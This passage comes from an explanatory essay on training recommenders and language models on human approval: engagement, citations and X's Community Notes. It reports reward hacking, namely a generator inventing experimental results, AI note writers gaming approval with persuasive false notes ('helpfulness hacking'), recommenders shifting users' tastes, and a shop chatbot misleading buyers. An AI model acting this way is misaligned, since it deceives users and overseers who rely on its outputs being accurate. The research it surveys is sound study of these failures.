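A platform that measures only how many items users view can't distinguish the second feed from the third. If it keeps making the feed more compulsive, engagement rises until the benefit to the user turns negative, and the user then quits altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". Engagement is a sound guide if impulse plays no part. It can also be sound up to a point if more compulsive items are more enjoyable.

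Return visits are a little more informative, because the considered side decides whether to visit. But they show only that visiting is no worse than staying away. Users of the last feed in the table gain nothing from it but still come back. The model also assumes that people correctly predict the benefit of a visit. Someone who opens an app out of habit may return even when it makes them worse off. This is a problem for companies that use retention to check whether other signals, such as hearts, reflect real value.

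### From clicks to surveys at YouTube

YouTube has twice changed the main signal it uses to recommend videos because the behaviour it measured was misleading. YouTube's own history of its recommender gives the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match, who clicks on a promising title and finds a fan talking about the match in a bedroom. The recommender counted that click as a success. In 2012 YouTube added watch time to its ranking, and views immediately fell by 20%. According to Cunningham and colleagues, YouTube reported that more users kept coming back in the long run.

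Watch time can also be high when viewers are not satisfied. A YouTube director quoted by PPC Land describes a viewer who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts watch time as valuable only if the rating is four or five. A model trained on these ratings predicts how other viewers would have answered. Fortune (2019) reports that in 2016 YouTube switched its recommender to focus on satisfaction.

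YouTube moved from clicks to watch time to satisfaction surveys, but satisfaction doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The company acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied by a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, it needed a standard that didn't depend on whether viewers were pleased, so it has evaluators assess videos against written guidelines, trains software to imitate their judgements, and demotes videos that the software classifies as likely to misinform.

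### Short-term costs and long-term gains

Better content can reduce engagement at first and increase it later. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above that of a comparison group after three months. YouTube itself reported only the gain, which it put at 0.5% over two and a half months.

In an experiment, Facebook removed some of its penalties for low-quality content, such as clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users. After two years, they were less active than the others. Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before launch, and Meta's live tests of its chatbot characters lasted a week. A test that short could easily have favoured the worse feed.

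Surveys might reveal a problem sooner than retention does. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used survey answers about individual items to rank content. In a 15-day test at Facebook, ranking political posts partly by whether users would call them "worth your time" cut views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms said at least one of their survey models was linked to long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

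Survey answers are scarce and hard to predict. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Answers also depend on the wording of the question, since people respond differently to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" An AI developer who replaced thumbs-up ratings with a survey would face the same difficulties.

### Can a recommender change what people want?

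A recommender could also increase engagement by changing its users' tastes. Suppose someone with broad tastes clicks on 30% of recommended videos, while a fan of one conspiracy channel clicks on 90%. A system rewarded for clicks over the next year would gain by turning the first kind of viewer into the second. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that training for engagement creates this incentive, and that a recommender can perform better if its users become more predictable. The incentive is weaker for a system that scores each item only by the immediate reaction, although such a system could still shift people's tastes by accident.

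*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) demonstrated the effect with simulated users. An unrestricted recommender scored 7.49 when judged by the preferences users ended up with, but −0.08 when judged by the preferences they started with. A version penalised for shifting preferences scored 5.28 and 6.21 respectively. A platform that measured only current reactions would choose the unrestricted recommender.

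Initial preferences aren't always the right standard, because people learn to enjoy things they once disliked. To decide which changes count as manipulation, we need to know how people want their own tastes to develop, which are called their meta-preferences.

The best evidence from real users comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, in which Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 Americans to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and shifted views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It also raised the share who followed conservative accounts from 8.0% to 11.7%. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, partly because people kept following accounts they had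 found through it.

This shows that a feed can change what people later choose to see, but not that X's system promoted those posts because they would change people, or that the change made anyone easier to engage. So far, the clearest examples of a recommender increasing engagement by changing people's choices come from simulations.

### Small effects on beliefs

Most experiments with ranking have barely changed people's political attitudes. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large changes typically shift broad outcomes, such as well-being and polarisation, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. The 2020 experiments with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram had no detectable effect on polarisation. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports the same result for an experiment that showed people fewer posts from politically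 like-minded sources.

One reason for caution is that removing an algorithm may not undo what it has already done, as Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of optimising engagement, because platforms mix measures of quality into their rankings and the chronological feeds weren't neutral. In 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources was 70% larger in Facebook's chronological feed than in its ranked feed, and 20% larger in Instagram's.

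*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. The study had 9,386 people install a browser extension that changed their feeds for up to six months. The rankings promoted material such as reliable news or posts likely to appeal to both parties, an approach related to bridging. On average, they reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. They had no significant effect on knowledge of the news, and users reported slightly worse experiences.

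Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than half a minute a day, while time on X rose by about a third of a minute. X's existing feed was therefore not the best available at holding people's attention, and the company could have used a less divisive one without losing any of that attention.

All these experiments changed the feeds of only a small share of users, so they couldn't show how publishers and politicians would respond if a platform changed everybody's feed. The main complaint about Facebook's 2018 change was about that response.

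### Choosing posts and writing answers

Chatbot developers face some of the same problems as these platforms. Both train their systems on quick reactions, and a small change in how they weight those reactions can alter what people see. When Meta gave heart reactions more weight in training, its chatbot said goodbye more often, much as Facebook favoured arguments when it gave posts points for comments.

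The analogy between recommenders and language models is imperfect, because a recommender can spread a false claim only if somebody has already published it, whereas a language model can write a new one to suit the person asking. Kleinberg and colleagues write that it "begins to stretch the metaphor" to imagine a host who can bioengineer chips so that guests eat as many as possible. A language model trained on whether people accept its output is closer to that host than a recommender is.

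On Facebook, publishers and political parties wrote the posts and had to work out for themselves what the ranking favoured. Training a language model on whether people accept its output directly changes the model that does the writing. This also gives developers more control, because they can train a chatbot to stop making misleading claims, whereas Facebook could only demote a misleading publisher. Many requests to a chatbot also have answers that someone can check, but there is no comparable way to check which holiday photo belongs at the top of a feed.

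The small effects of ranking on beliefs are weak evidence of how far a chatbot could mislead its users. A person scrolling through a feed glimpses posts on many subjects, but a chatbot can argue about one subject for as long as the user keeps replying. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o moved belief in a conspiracy theory by about 12 points out of 100. Altering people's feeds for six months narrowed the gap between their feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 points. The two scales measure different things, but a feed experiment is unlikely to detect the kind of persuasion that happens in a conversation.

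## What do citation counts reward?

Researchers cite earlier work to support a claim, to credit an idea or to disagree with it, and a citation count adds all of these together. In human science, citation counts seem to measure interest much better than truth, even though citing takes more thought than clicking a thumbs-up and the people who do it are usually experts. Citations may therefore be less safe to train on than they seem.

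### Do sound findings get more citations?

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compares citations of 80 papers from leading psychology, economics and general science journals with the results of three large projects that repeated published experiments. A finding counted as replicated if the new experiment produced a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

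By the end of 2019, papers that failed this test had on average 153 more citations than papers that passed, or about 16 more a year. For comparison, papers in *Nature* and *Science* averaged roughly 40 a year. The gap remained after the failures were reported, and only 12% of the later citations checked mentioned the failure.

Before the replications, researchers in each field bet on the results and predicted them well, and the papers they bet against tended to have more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting, which could produce this pattern by itself. If a journal accepts some papers because they are interesting and others because their evidence is strong, the interesting ones will have weaker evidence on average, even if the two qualities are unrelated among the papers it receives.

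Results from other studies are more mixed. In the psychology project alone, the citation gap was small and not statistically significant, and *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* concludes that citations don't predict replicability in psychology. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found the opposite of Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's result. Among computer models of biological systems published from 2013 to 2020, reproducible ones averaged 3.4 more citations than non-reproducible ones. One likely reason is that other researchers can build on a model only if they can get it to run.

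Scientists cite a paper less after it fails to replicate, but the change is gradual. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers before and after a published failure. They estimated that the failure cut citations by 14%, from 24.1 to 20.8 a year, and that the decline grew over time. Other criticism published in the same years may explain part of the decline.

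Even this correction requires someone to repeat the work. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found an eligible replication for only 24 of 89 highly cited studies.

### How a weak claim becomes a fact

*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that authors choose which papers to cite mainly for how well they will persuade readers, and less for their relevance or validity. If many authors do this, a claim can look well established without any new evidence.

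*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced one such claim through 242 papers. The claim was that muscle fibres in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce β amyloid and are damaged by it. β amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease.

The most influential data supporting the claim came from four papers by one laboratory. Six other papers reported data that weakened or refuted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28. The four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to all ten.

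Review articles then spread the claim further. By 2007, 95% of the chains of citations ran through four reviews by a single research group, none of which contained new data on the claim. Some authors also misstated their sources. One paper had suggested that deposits of β amyloid "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it while stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Three papers cited a study as confirming the claim, although it had found no β amyloid in three of its five patients.

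None of this proves the claim false, and Greenberg studied only one belief. But *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the same pattern in research on removing tumours that have spread to the lungs. Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) found it on a larger scale in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*. They examined 3,693 documents connected with the familiar claims that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw.

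Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for these figures contained original data. Between 60% and 80% of the citation chains ended in a document that had no data or didn't include the figure. At least six documents cited a United Nations report for the 40% figure, but the report doesn't contain it. Real references like these can mislead readers, as can the ones that language models invent.

Both figures could still be roughly right. Puy and colleagues calculate that irrigation could account for 18% to 50% of crops and 45% to 90% of water withdrawals. Thousands of repetitions had made the figures look much more certain than that.

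Researchers also have a reason to inflate their citation counts, because most universities consider citations when deciding on promotions. A reviewer can press authors to cite the reviewer's own papers, and groups of authors can agree to cite one another. *Detecting anomalous referencing patterns in PubMed papers* describes a way to find likely cases by looking for researchers who repeatedly receive an improbable number of citations from single papers by other people. The method can show where to investigate, but it can't prove misconduct.

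### Training a model to predict citations

Tong and colleagues turned citation counts into a reward for proposing research ideas. They started with 2.1 million preprints posted up to 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield with similar dates, since older papers and papers in busier fields collect more citations. They kept a pair only if the counts differed by at least eight and by at least 30% of the higher count, so a pair with 100 and 75 citations wouldn't qualify. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

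They then trained a judge, a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasons in writing, and predicts which has more citations. It earns one point if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. At this stage the reward depends on correctness, because the citation counts are known.

In the tests, the judge saw each pair twice, with the papers in both orders, and had to be right both times. Random guessing would therefore score about 25%. These are the results for the judge that did best on the main test, a model with 30 billion parameters:

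| What the judge had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Peer-review scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Four strong general models scored between 68.7% and 81.6% on the main test. The best, GPT-5.4 Thinking, came within about a point of the trained judge. The tests also leave out pairs of papers with similar citation counts. In the main test, one paper in each pair had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more.

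Training improved the judge's accuracy by 8 to 12 points even when both papers in a pair were linked to the same computer scientist, or when their topics were closely matched, so fame alone doesn't explain the judge's success.

### Rewarding ideas that would be cited

The second model, the generator, reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and proposes eight follow-up ideas, each as a title and abstract. The judge compares every idea with the other seven. An idea's reward is the share of those comparisons it wins, so an idea that beats five of the seven earns 0.71. Because the reward is purely relative, training still reinforces the most appealing idea even if all eight are unworkable.

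Tong and colleagues evaluated the generator by having GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro vote on which of two ideas would be cited more. Ideas from the larger trained generator beat those from its untrained version 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% of the time when the starting papers came from after the training period.

Part of that gain did not come from citation data. A generator trained with an ordinary language model, not trained on citations, as the judge also beat the untrained version 73.0% and 70.5% of the time.

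The trained generator won an average of 54.2% of comparisons against ideas from the three models that did the voting, up from 30.3% before training. It beat GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but lost to Gemini 3 Pro.

All of these figures are language models' predictions of popularity. The three voters together judged 84.4% of pairs of real papers correctly, but generated ideas have no citation counts to check the predictions against. Tong and colleagues report no ratings by human experts and acknowledge that nobody has tested the ideas in an experiment.

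### What the reward leaves out

No step in the training checks whether a claim is true. This may do limited harm when the judge compares real papers, because researchers who report a large improvement have usually run an experiment and found one. A bold claim in an abstract is therefore some evidence of a real result, but the generator can write the same claim without running an experiment.

The trained model does invent results. Its instructions ask for an abstract like that of a typical academic paper, and typical abstracts report results. In one proposal, for a financial model called MarketFlow, it wrote that the method had made fewer reasoning errors than existing models on a new benchmark, but no such evaluation took place. The untrained model also invented results, so training didn't cause this, and Tong and colleagues don't measure whether training made the inventions bolder. But the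 judge can't penalise an invented result, and will reward it if it makes an idea sound more citable.

The judge's reasoning shows what it has learned to reward. In one test it compared a report on Kimi k1.5, a language model, with a paper whose proofs had passed a computer proof checker. It described the proof paper as rigorous and valuable but predicted more citations for the Kimi report, because that report covered a fashionable topic and had record scores. The Kimi report did get more citations. Training a generator to score well with that judge creates an incentive to choose fashionable topics over careful proofs.

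Tong and colleagues defend citations as the considered verdict of a community. They draw on the philosopher David Hume, who thought that good judges could together set a standard for taste, and they argue that one person's preferences can't stand in for a whole field's. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to learn which questions researchers find worth pursuing. The judge's success with peer-review scores also supports it, although that test used only papers rated near the top or bottom.

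This argument is weaker when used to defend citations as evidence that an answer is right. Hume's judges have to examine the work, whereas many of the authors in Greenberg's network relied on reviews that contained no data. Citation counts also don't always reflect long consideration. Tong and colleagues counted citations to the 2025 papers in July 2026, when the newest were about seven months old. They accept that citations are imperfect and that some important papers aren't widely read for years.

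### When the answer key is made of citations

A benchmark can detect a model that confuses popularity with quality only if its answer key distinguishes the two. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, asked ten language models to score 300 papers from six fields, then compared the results with a "gold standard" score from 0 to 100.

Citations make up 29.5% of that score, the journal's standing 15.3%, and the size and international spread of the team 10.1%. The rest covers the breadth of a paper's references and several measures of novelty. Gao and colleagues based the weights largely on how well each quality predicted citations and journal standing among 998 quantum physics papers, then applied the same weights to every field, including medicine.

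No part of the score measures correctness. Moving a study from a low-ranked journal to a prestigious one raises its score, but discovering that its result is false doesn't change the score unless people stop citing it. Gao and colleagues plan to add judgements by human experts.

Most of the models came closer to the gold standard when they could look up publication records, including citation counts. This is unsurprising, since those records contain much of the answer. Even then, the models' novelty scores barely correlated with the benchmark's.

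Gao and colleagues want automated research systems to use this kind of judgement to decide which ideas to pursue. Such a system would favour ideas that resemble work that already gets cited, and the benchmark would score this preference as good taste.

### What happens when models do the citing?

Researchers increasingly use language models to search the literature and draft reviews, so some future citations will reflect the models' preferences. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested those preferences. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wrote 120 short articles. For each article, the model saw 30 randomly chosen papers and could cite at most ten.

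The models saw real titles and abstracts with made-up author names and shuffled dates, and no journal names or citation counts. They still kept choosing the same papers. The 12 most popular received between 23% and 30% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice. Each model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although each paper had appeared about 30 times.

These preferences came mostly from the content of the papers. When the researchers paired the titles and abstracts with different invented authors and dates, the preferences followed the titles and abstracts. Rewording the abstracts made almost no difference. The models tended to favour theory and general methods over applied work.

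The models also largely agreed with one another, with an average correlation of about 0.7 between their preferences. This reduces the value of asking several of them. Averaging n equally noisy scores with correlation ρ reduces random variation as much as averaging this many independent scores:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For eleven models and a correlation of 0.7, the formula gives about 1.4. Alemohammad and colleagues found that even the best mixture of the models kept about 55% of the average model's excess agreement between reference lists.

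Eight human experts did some of the same tasks, and their combined choices looked random. Alemohammad and colleagues estimate that any shared preference among the experts was at most 7.5% as strong as the average model's. But one person did 41 of the 53 tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence of how widely experts agree. The researchers also didn't check whether the favoured papers were more accurate. If they were, the models' agreement would be a strength, though the models would still share any mistakes.

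The researchers also added the models' own articles to the pool and repeated the exercise for eleven more rounds with eight of the models. As real papers became rarer, the models cited them more often when those papers appeared, rising from 33% of the time at the start to 63% in the last round. But there were so many generated papers by then that real ones received only 15.6% of all citations.

Being cited didn't make a paper more likely to appear again, so this experiment doesn't show a self-reinforcing loop, but training on citations could create one. If models write more of the literature, future citation counts will partly reflect which papers models tend to cite. A judge trained on those counts would learn those tendencies and pass them on to the next generator as if they were scientists' own judgment.

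### Could AI safety research convince people without being sound?

John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, worries about this kind of failure in research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he argues that companies will ask AI to solve alignment for them, receive work that looks good but misses the hard parts, and trust that work enough to build a far more powerful system. This can happen without any plotting by the AI, as long as it is better at satisfying its readers than at solving the problem. Training on readers' approval could produce such an AI.

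One reply is that checking research is easier than doing it. Jan Leike made this argument in 2022, when he led alignment research at OpenAI. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes experimental work, which researchers have established ways to check, from conceptual arguments, which are harder to evaluate.

The bets on replications give Leike's reply some support. When asked whether a finding would replicate, experts predicted well, even though the papers they doubted had more citations. So asking reviewers of AI-written research to predict the result of a specific test may reveal doubts that their citations would not show.

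But those experts were judging experiments that somebody could repeat. If an AI argues that its method will keep a much more capable successor safe, nobody can run the decisive test until the successor exists. Reviewers would have to rely on the argument and whatever indirect evidence they could find. In Greenberg's case, citations supporting the claim kept growing even though direct evidence against it had been in print for twelve years.

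## Does it help to require agreement across opposing groups?

Approval is harder to win if it has to come from people who usually disagree. X applies this requirement, called bridging, to Community Notes, the short fact-checks that users write and rate. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, and they now write about half of the notes readers see. Community Notes therefore shows what happens when AI systems compete for approval from people with opposing politics.

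### How bridging works

Contributors rate each proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). As Li, De and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, X's software then fits this formula to the ratings:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

μ is people's general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how generous this rater is compared with others. fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and fₙ is the note's. Nobody declares their politics, so the software infers viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom. The product fᵤ × fₙ covers approval that comes from a shared viewpoint. Whatever approval is left over goes into iₙ, the note's helpfulness score.

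According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note appears under a post only if it scores at least 0.40, has a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and passes some further checks.

In this invented example, 80 left-leaning raters (viewpoint −1) and 20 right-leaning raters (viewpoint +1) judge two notes. μ + iᵤ is 0.2 for every rater.

| Note | Left's rating | Right's rating | Overall average | Note's viewpoint | Note's score |
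|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loved by one side | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Liked by both sides | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.5 |

A simple average would favour the note that the left loves, but X would show only the note that both sides like.

The real software also pulls scores towards zero, as if every note began with about nine ratings that added nothing to its score. The note that both sides like would therefore need 36 ratings to reach 0.40. This helps prevent a few lucky ratings from getting a note published, but it delays publication. Laprevotte reports that only 9% of notes ever appear, on average 26 hours after the post.

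### Partisan errors and shared errors

People may approve of a note because they recognise good evidence, because it suits their side, or because it is well written and looks well sourced. Bridging discounts approval that comes from one side. It can't separate good evidence from good presentation, because each appeals to raters on both sides.

Suppose a note wrongly says that a video is several years old, and cites a plausible source that nobody opens. If both sides give it 0.8, it scores 0.6 in the example above and appears under the post, because the formula doesn't take into account whether the note is true.

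A true note can also fail. If the left gives a correction 1.0 and the right gives it 0.1, it scores only 0.35. During the 2026 race for mayor of Los Angeles, a false rumour spread on X that Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes. Contributors wrote about fifty notes to correct it, but none appeared because raters couldn't agree, DiResta writes in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*. Fortune (2024) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, examined 283 misleading posts about US elections and found that X didn't display the accurate notes written for 209 of them.

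Bridging also relies on raters being sincere. Laprevotte cites research in which strategically placed accounts faked agreement between the parties, and simulations in which 5–20% of raters, acting together, suppressed helpful notes.

### "Helpfulness hacking"

Li and colleagues proposed training language models on the community's ratings. A reward model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a note, and software would combine those predictions into an expected helpfulness score, which would serve as the reward.

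They also warned that a model trained to maximise helpfulness scores might learn to write persuasive, seemingly neutral notes that are wrong, which they called "helpfulness hacking". Better models could make this worse because they could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. Three of the paper's authors worked on Community Notes at X and also helped write the 2026 account of the AI system that now writes about half of the notes X displays.

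That account, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), describes X's own AI, the Community Writer. It works in five steps:

1. One model predicts which posts are likely to receive a helpful note, so that the system can skip most of the others.
2. Two versions of X's chatbot model Grok research each remaining post and write up to three drafts each. One is a general model, while the other, CN Grok, has extra training on Community Notes data.
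3. A small model trained on past ratings picks the best draft from each version.
4. Several filters discard weak drafts. One is a customised Grok that predicts whether raters will find the note helpful, and another compares the draft with about 200 recent successes and failures.
5. Once a note is up for rating, another model checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it looks likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

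CN Grok's training uses "inputs about what people previously found helpful". Miller and colleagues don't describe the training algorithm or say whether it uses a reward, so the training may or may not follow the method proposed in 2025. But even without that training, the system would favour notes that people approve of, because it repeatedly selects drafts by their predicted approval.

Some steps do examine the evidence. Both versions of Grok can decline to write a note if they can't find adequate sources. When a post contains pictures or video, another filter compares them with screenshots of the sources. If a note says a clip is old, for instance, the source has to contain the same clip. This filter could catch errors that raters would miss, but only the kinds it checks for.

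In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while its notes took up only 22% of contributors' ratings. Deleting unpromising notes early helps explain this efficiency. In a separate count, the publication Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May. A mistake one of these systems tends to make can therefore turn up in many notes.

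X also limits how many notes each AI writer can submit, based on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all notes submitted

A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, one with 15% can submit 200, and one with 20% can submit the maximum of 500. The limit protects volunteers from having to rate too many poor notes, but an accurate note and a convincing false one raise the hit rate equally if raters approve both.

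Suppose a careful AI writer makes no mistakes and has a hit rate of 12%. A more persuasive one has a hit rate of 18%, but a tenth of its published notes are wrong. X's formula allows the careful writer 110 notes a day and the persuasive writer 380. If raters reject no notes outright, readers see about 13 correct notes a day from the careful writer, and about 62 correct and 7 wrong ones from the persuasive writer.

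### Can raters improve an AI's draft?

In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May, covering 10,600 posts.

About 40% of suggestions were challenges to a claim, 21% were about whether the post needed a note, and 16% were requests for more context. Grok was most likely to adopt criticisms of sources (37.7%) and editing suggestions (31.3%). It rarely acted on objections to the use of AI (4%) or on personal value judgements (1.2%). It adopted concrete suggestions more often than vague ones.

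Revision generally raised helpfulness scores, though many notes got worse before they got better. Adopting a challenge to a claim was associated with a gain of 0.085, which is substantial when a note needs a score of 0.40 to appear. Grok most often adopted criticisms of sources, but these had no statistically clear effect on the score. There was also no sign that raters preferred changes they could verify. The analysis covers only 285 revisions, so it could have missed real effects.

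Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. The main reason seems to be that too few people rated them. A note needs about ten ratings to be shown, but the median collaborative note had only five raters across all its versions. Ratings also started over with each revision, and only 41% of those who rated the first version rated the second.

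The raters held more polarised views than those who rated other notes, which may have made agreement harder. 76.5% of the posts had no other proposed note, so these posts may have been harder to check or less visible. The low success rate is therefore weak evidence of whether the notes were accurate.

### Has anyone checked whether AI notes are true?

The main evaluations of AI-written notes measure approval, not accuracy. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, a think tank, examined seven months of data up to March 2026. Among notes that received a final verdict, raters judged 88.8% of AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5% of human ones. Purnell treats this as evidence of higher quality, but also says that AI writers "appear specifically optimized" for the bridging algorithm's criteria, which would also produce a high success rate.

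In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. This advantage shrank towards both political extremes, more steeply on the right.

Raters who liked a note could say why, and they credited AI notes with good sources more often (58.2% against 51.2%). AI notes also cited websites with better ratings for factual reporting. But Li and Bakker didn't check whether the cited pages supported the notes, or whether the notes were true. In Search Arena, answers gained almost as many votes from irrelevant citations as from supporting ones, so a link to a reputable site doesn't show that a note is well supported.

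The study's closest measure of accuracy is how often raters who found fault with a note marked it as incorrect. They did so 24.0% of the time for AI notes and 22.6% of the time for human notes, a difference that could be due to chance. The notes may have been about equally accurate, or raters may have missed more of the AI's errors because its notes were better presented. Raters were more likely to complain that a note was unnecessary when it came from the AI (36.6% against 25.7%), often because it had corrected a joke as if it were a serious claim.

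Miller and colleagues also judge the Community Writer by approval, views and the number of ratings it uses. They cite an audit that found 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. That result is encouraging for Community Notes, but the audit appeared in 2024, before AI writers joined.

Raters do catch some AI errors. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes raters rejecting a proposed AI note that called President Trump a "private citizen" during his second term, though that mistake is easy to spot. Another AI note wrongly claimed that footage of an October 2025 protest in Boston dated from 2017. X never approved it, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on the claim in a since-deleted post. Bridging controls which notes X displays, but contributors can see and share the rest.

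*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) offers a rough check that doesn't depend on raters' approval. It compares the notes with Grok's verdicts on posts from January and February 2026 that users had asked Grok to verify. X displayed notes on 7.0% of the posts Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. The gap arose partly because people wrote fewer notes on posts judged true, but raters contributed too. Where someone had written a note calling a post misleading, X displayed one on 27.5% of the posts judged false and 15.5% of those judged true.

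So approval tracked correctness to some extent. But by these figures, Grok had judged the post true in roughly a fifth of the cases where readers saw a note. Some of those notes may be right, since more than a third corrected details or added context without disputing the main claim. Others may look wrong only because Grok misjudged the post. When Wack and Warren had another AI system judge a sample of the posts, its verdict matched 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Grok may also make the same mistakes as AI note writers that use it for research, as Li and Bakker's did.

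Wack and Warren didn't separate AI notes from human ones, so even this check can't show whether AI writers win approval for more false notes. X publishes the notes and their ratings, even for notes it never displayed, so fact-checkers could identify a sample of wrong notes without knowing who wrote them, then count how many of those notes raters had approved. That would give false acceptance rates for AI and human writers, which none of these studies reports.

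## How can uptake be used without rewarding dishonesty?

Bridging does nothing about a false claim that people on every side find convincing. Other remedies delay feedback until people know more, remove the reward for agreement, or stop using people's reactions to judge facts. Researchers have tested most of them only on small models.

### Asking people after the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested delayed feedback in a simulated shop like the one in *Machine Bullshit*. The customer, played by a language model, needed a particular feature, but only the chatbot could see the specifications. After deciding what to buy, the customer said which of two conversations was better. In one version of the training, the customer judged immediately. In the other, the customer judged after a language model had simulated the outcome, for instance that the new television lacked 8K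 resolution.

The researchers also scored how much the customer really benefited. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when $1,200 would have been enough scored 0.8. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings on a scale from −1 to 1:

| When the customer judged | Rating | Real benefit |
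|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, ratings rose during training while the real benefit fell. Hindsight feedback reversed this because a false claim can change what a customer expects from a television but not what the television does. For this to work, the simulator has to determine the outcome without relying on what the chatbot said.

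Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other with hindsight. Right after the conversation, people rated the immediate-feedback version 3.74 out of 5 and the hindsight version 3.69. Once buyers had learned whether their product met their needs, the immediate-feedback version averaged 2.65, with a regret rate of 64%, and the hindsight version averaged 3.71, with a regret rate of 23%. A live test that collected only immediate ratings would have shown almost no difference between the two.

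The shop is an easy case for simulation, because each purchase has one outcome that follows directly from a list of specifications. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of cause and effect will need something more elaborate. A simulator also needs to be accurate about the relevant facts. If it wrongly treats antibiotics as a cure for colds, it will report that the patient took them and recovered. People in the study who didn't buy anything received no further information, so their second rating couldn't penalise a chatbot that had talked them out of a good purchase.

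Real outcomes avoid the simulator's mistakes but take time to arrive. If each month's consequences matter 90% as much as the previous month's, a bound in *RLHS* implies that a rating collected after a year can miss up to 28% of what was at stake, and one collected after two years up to 8%. A company that updates its model every few hours would have replaced the rated model long before either rating arrived.

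### Taking agreement out of the reward

A developer who can't wait could correct the reward itself. The penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived applies when a user has signalled a false belief:

corrected reward = r(y) − λ × A(y)

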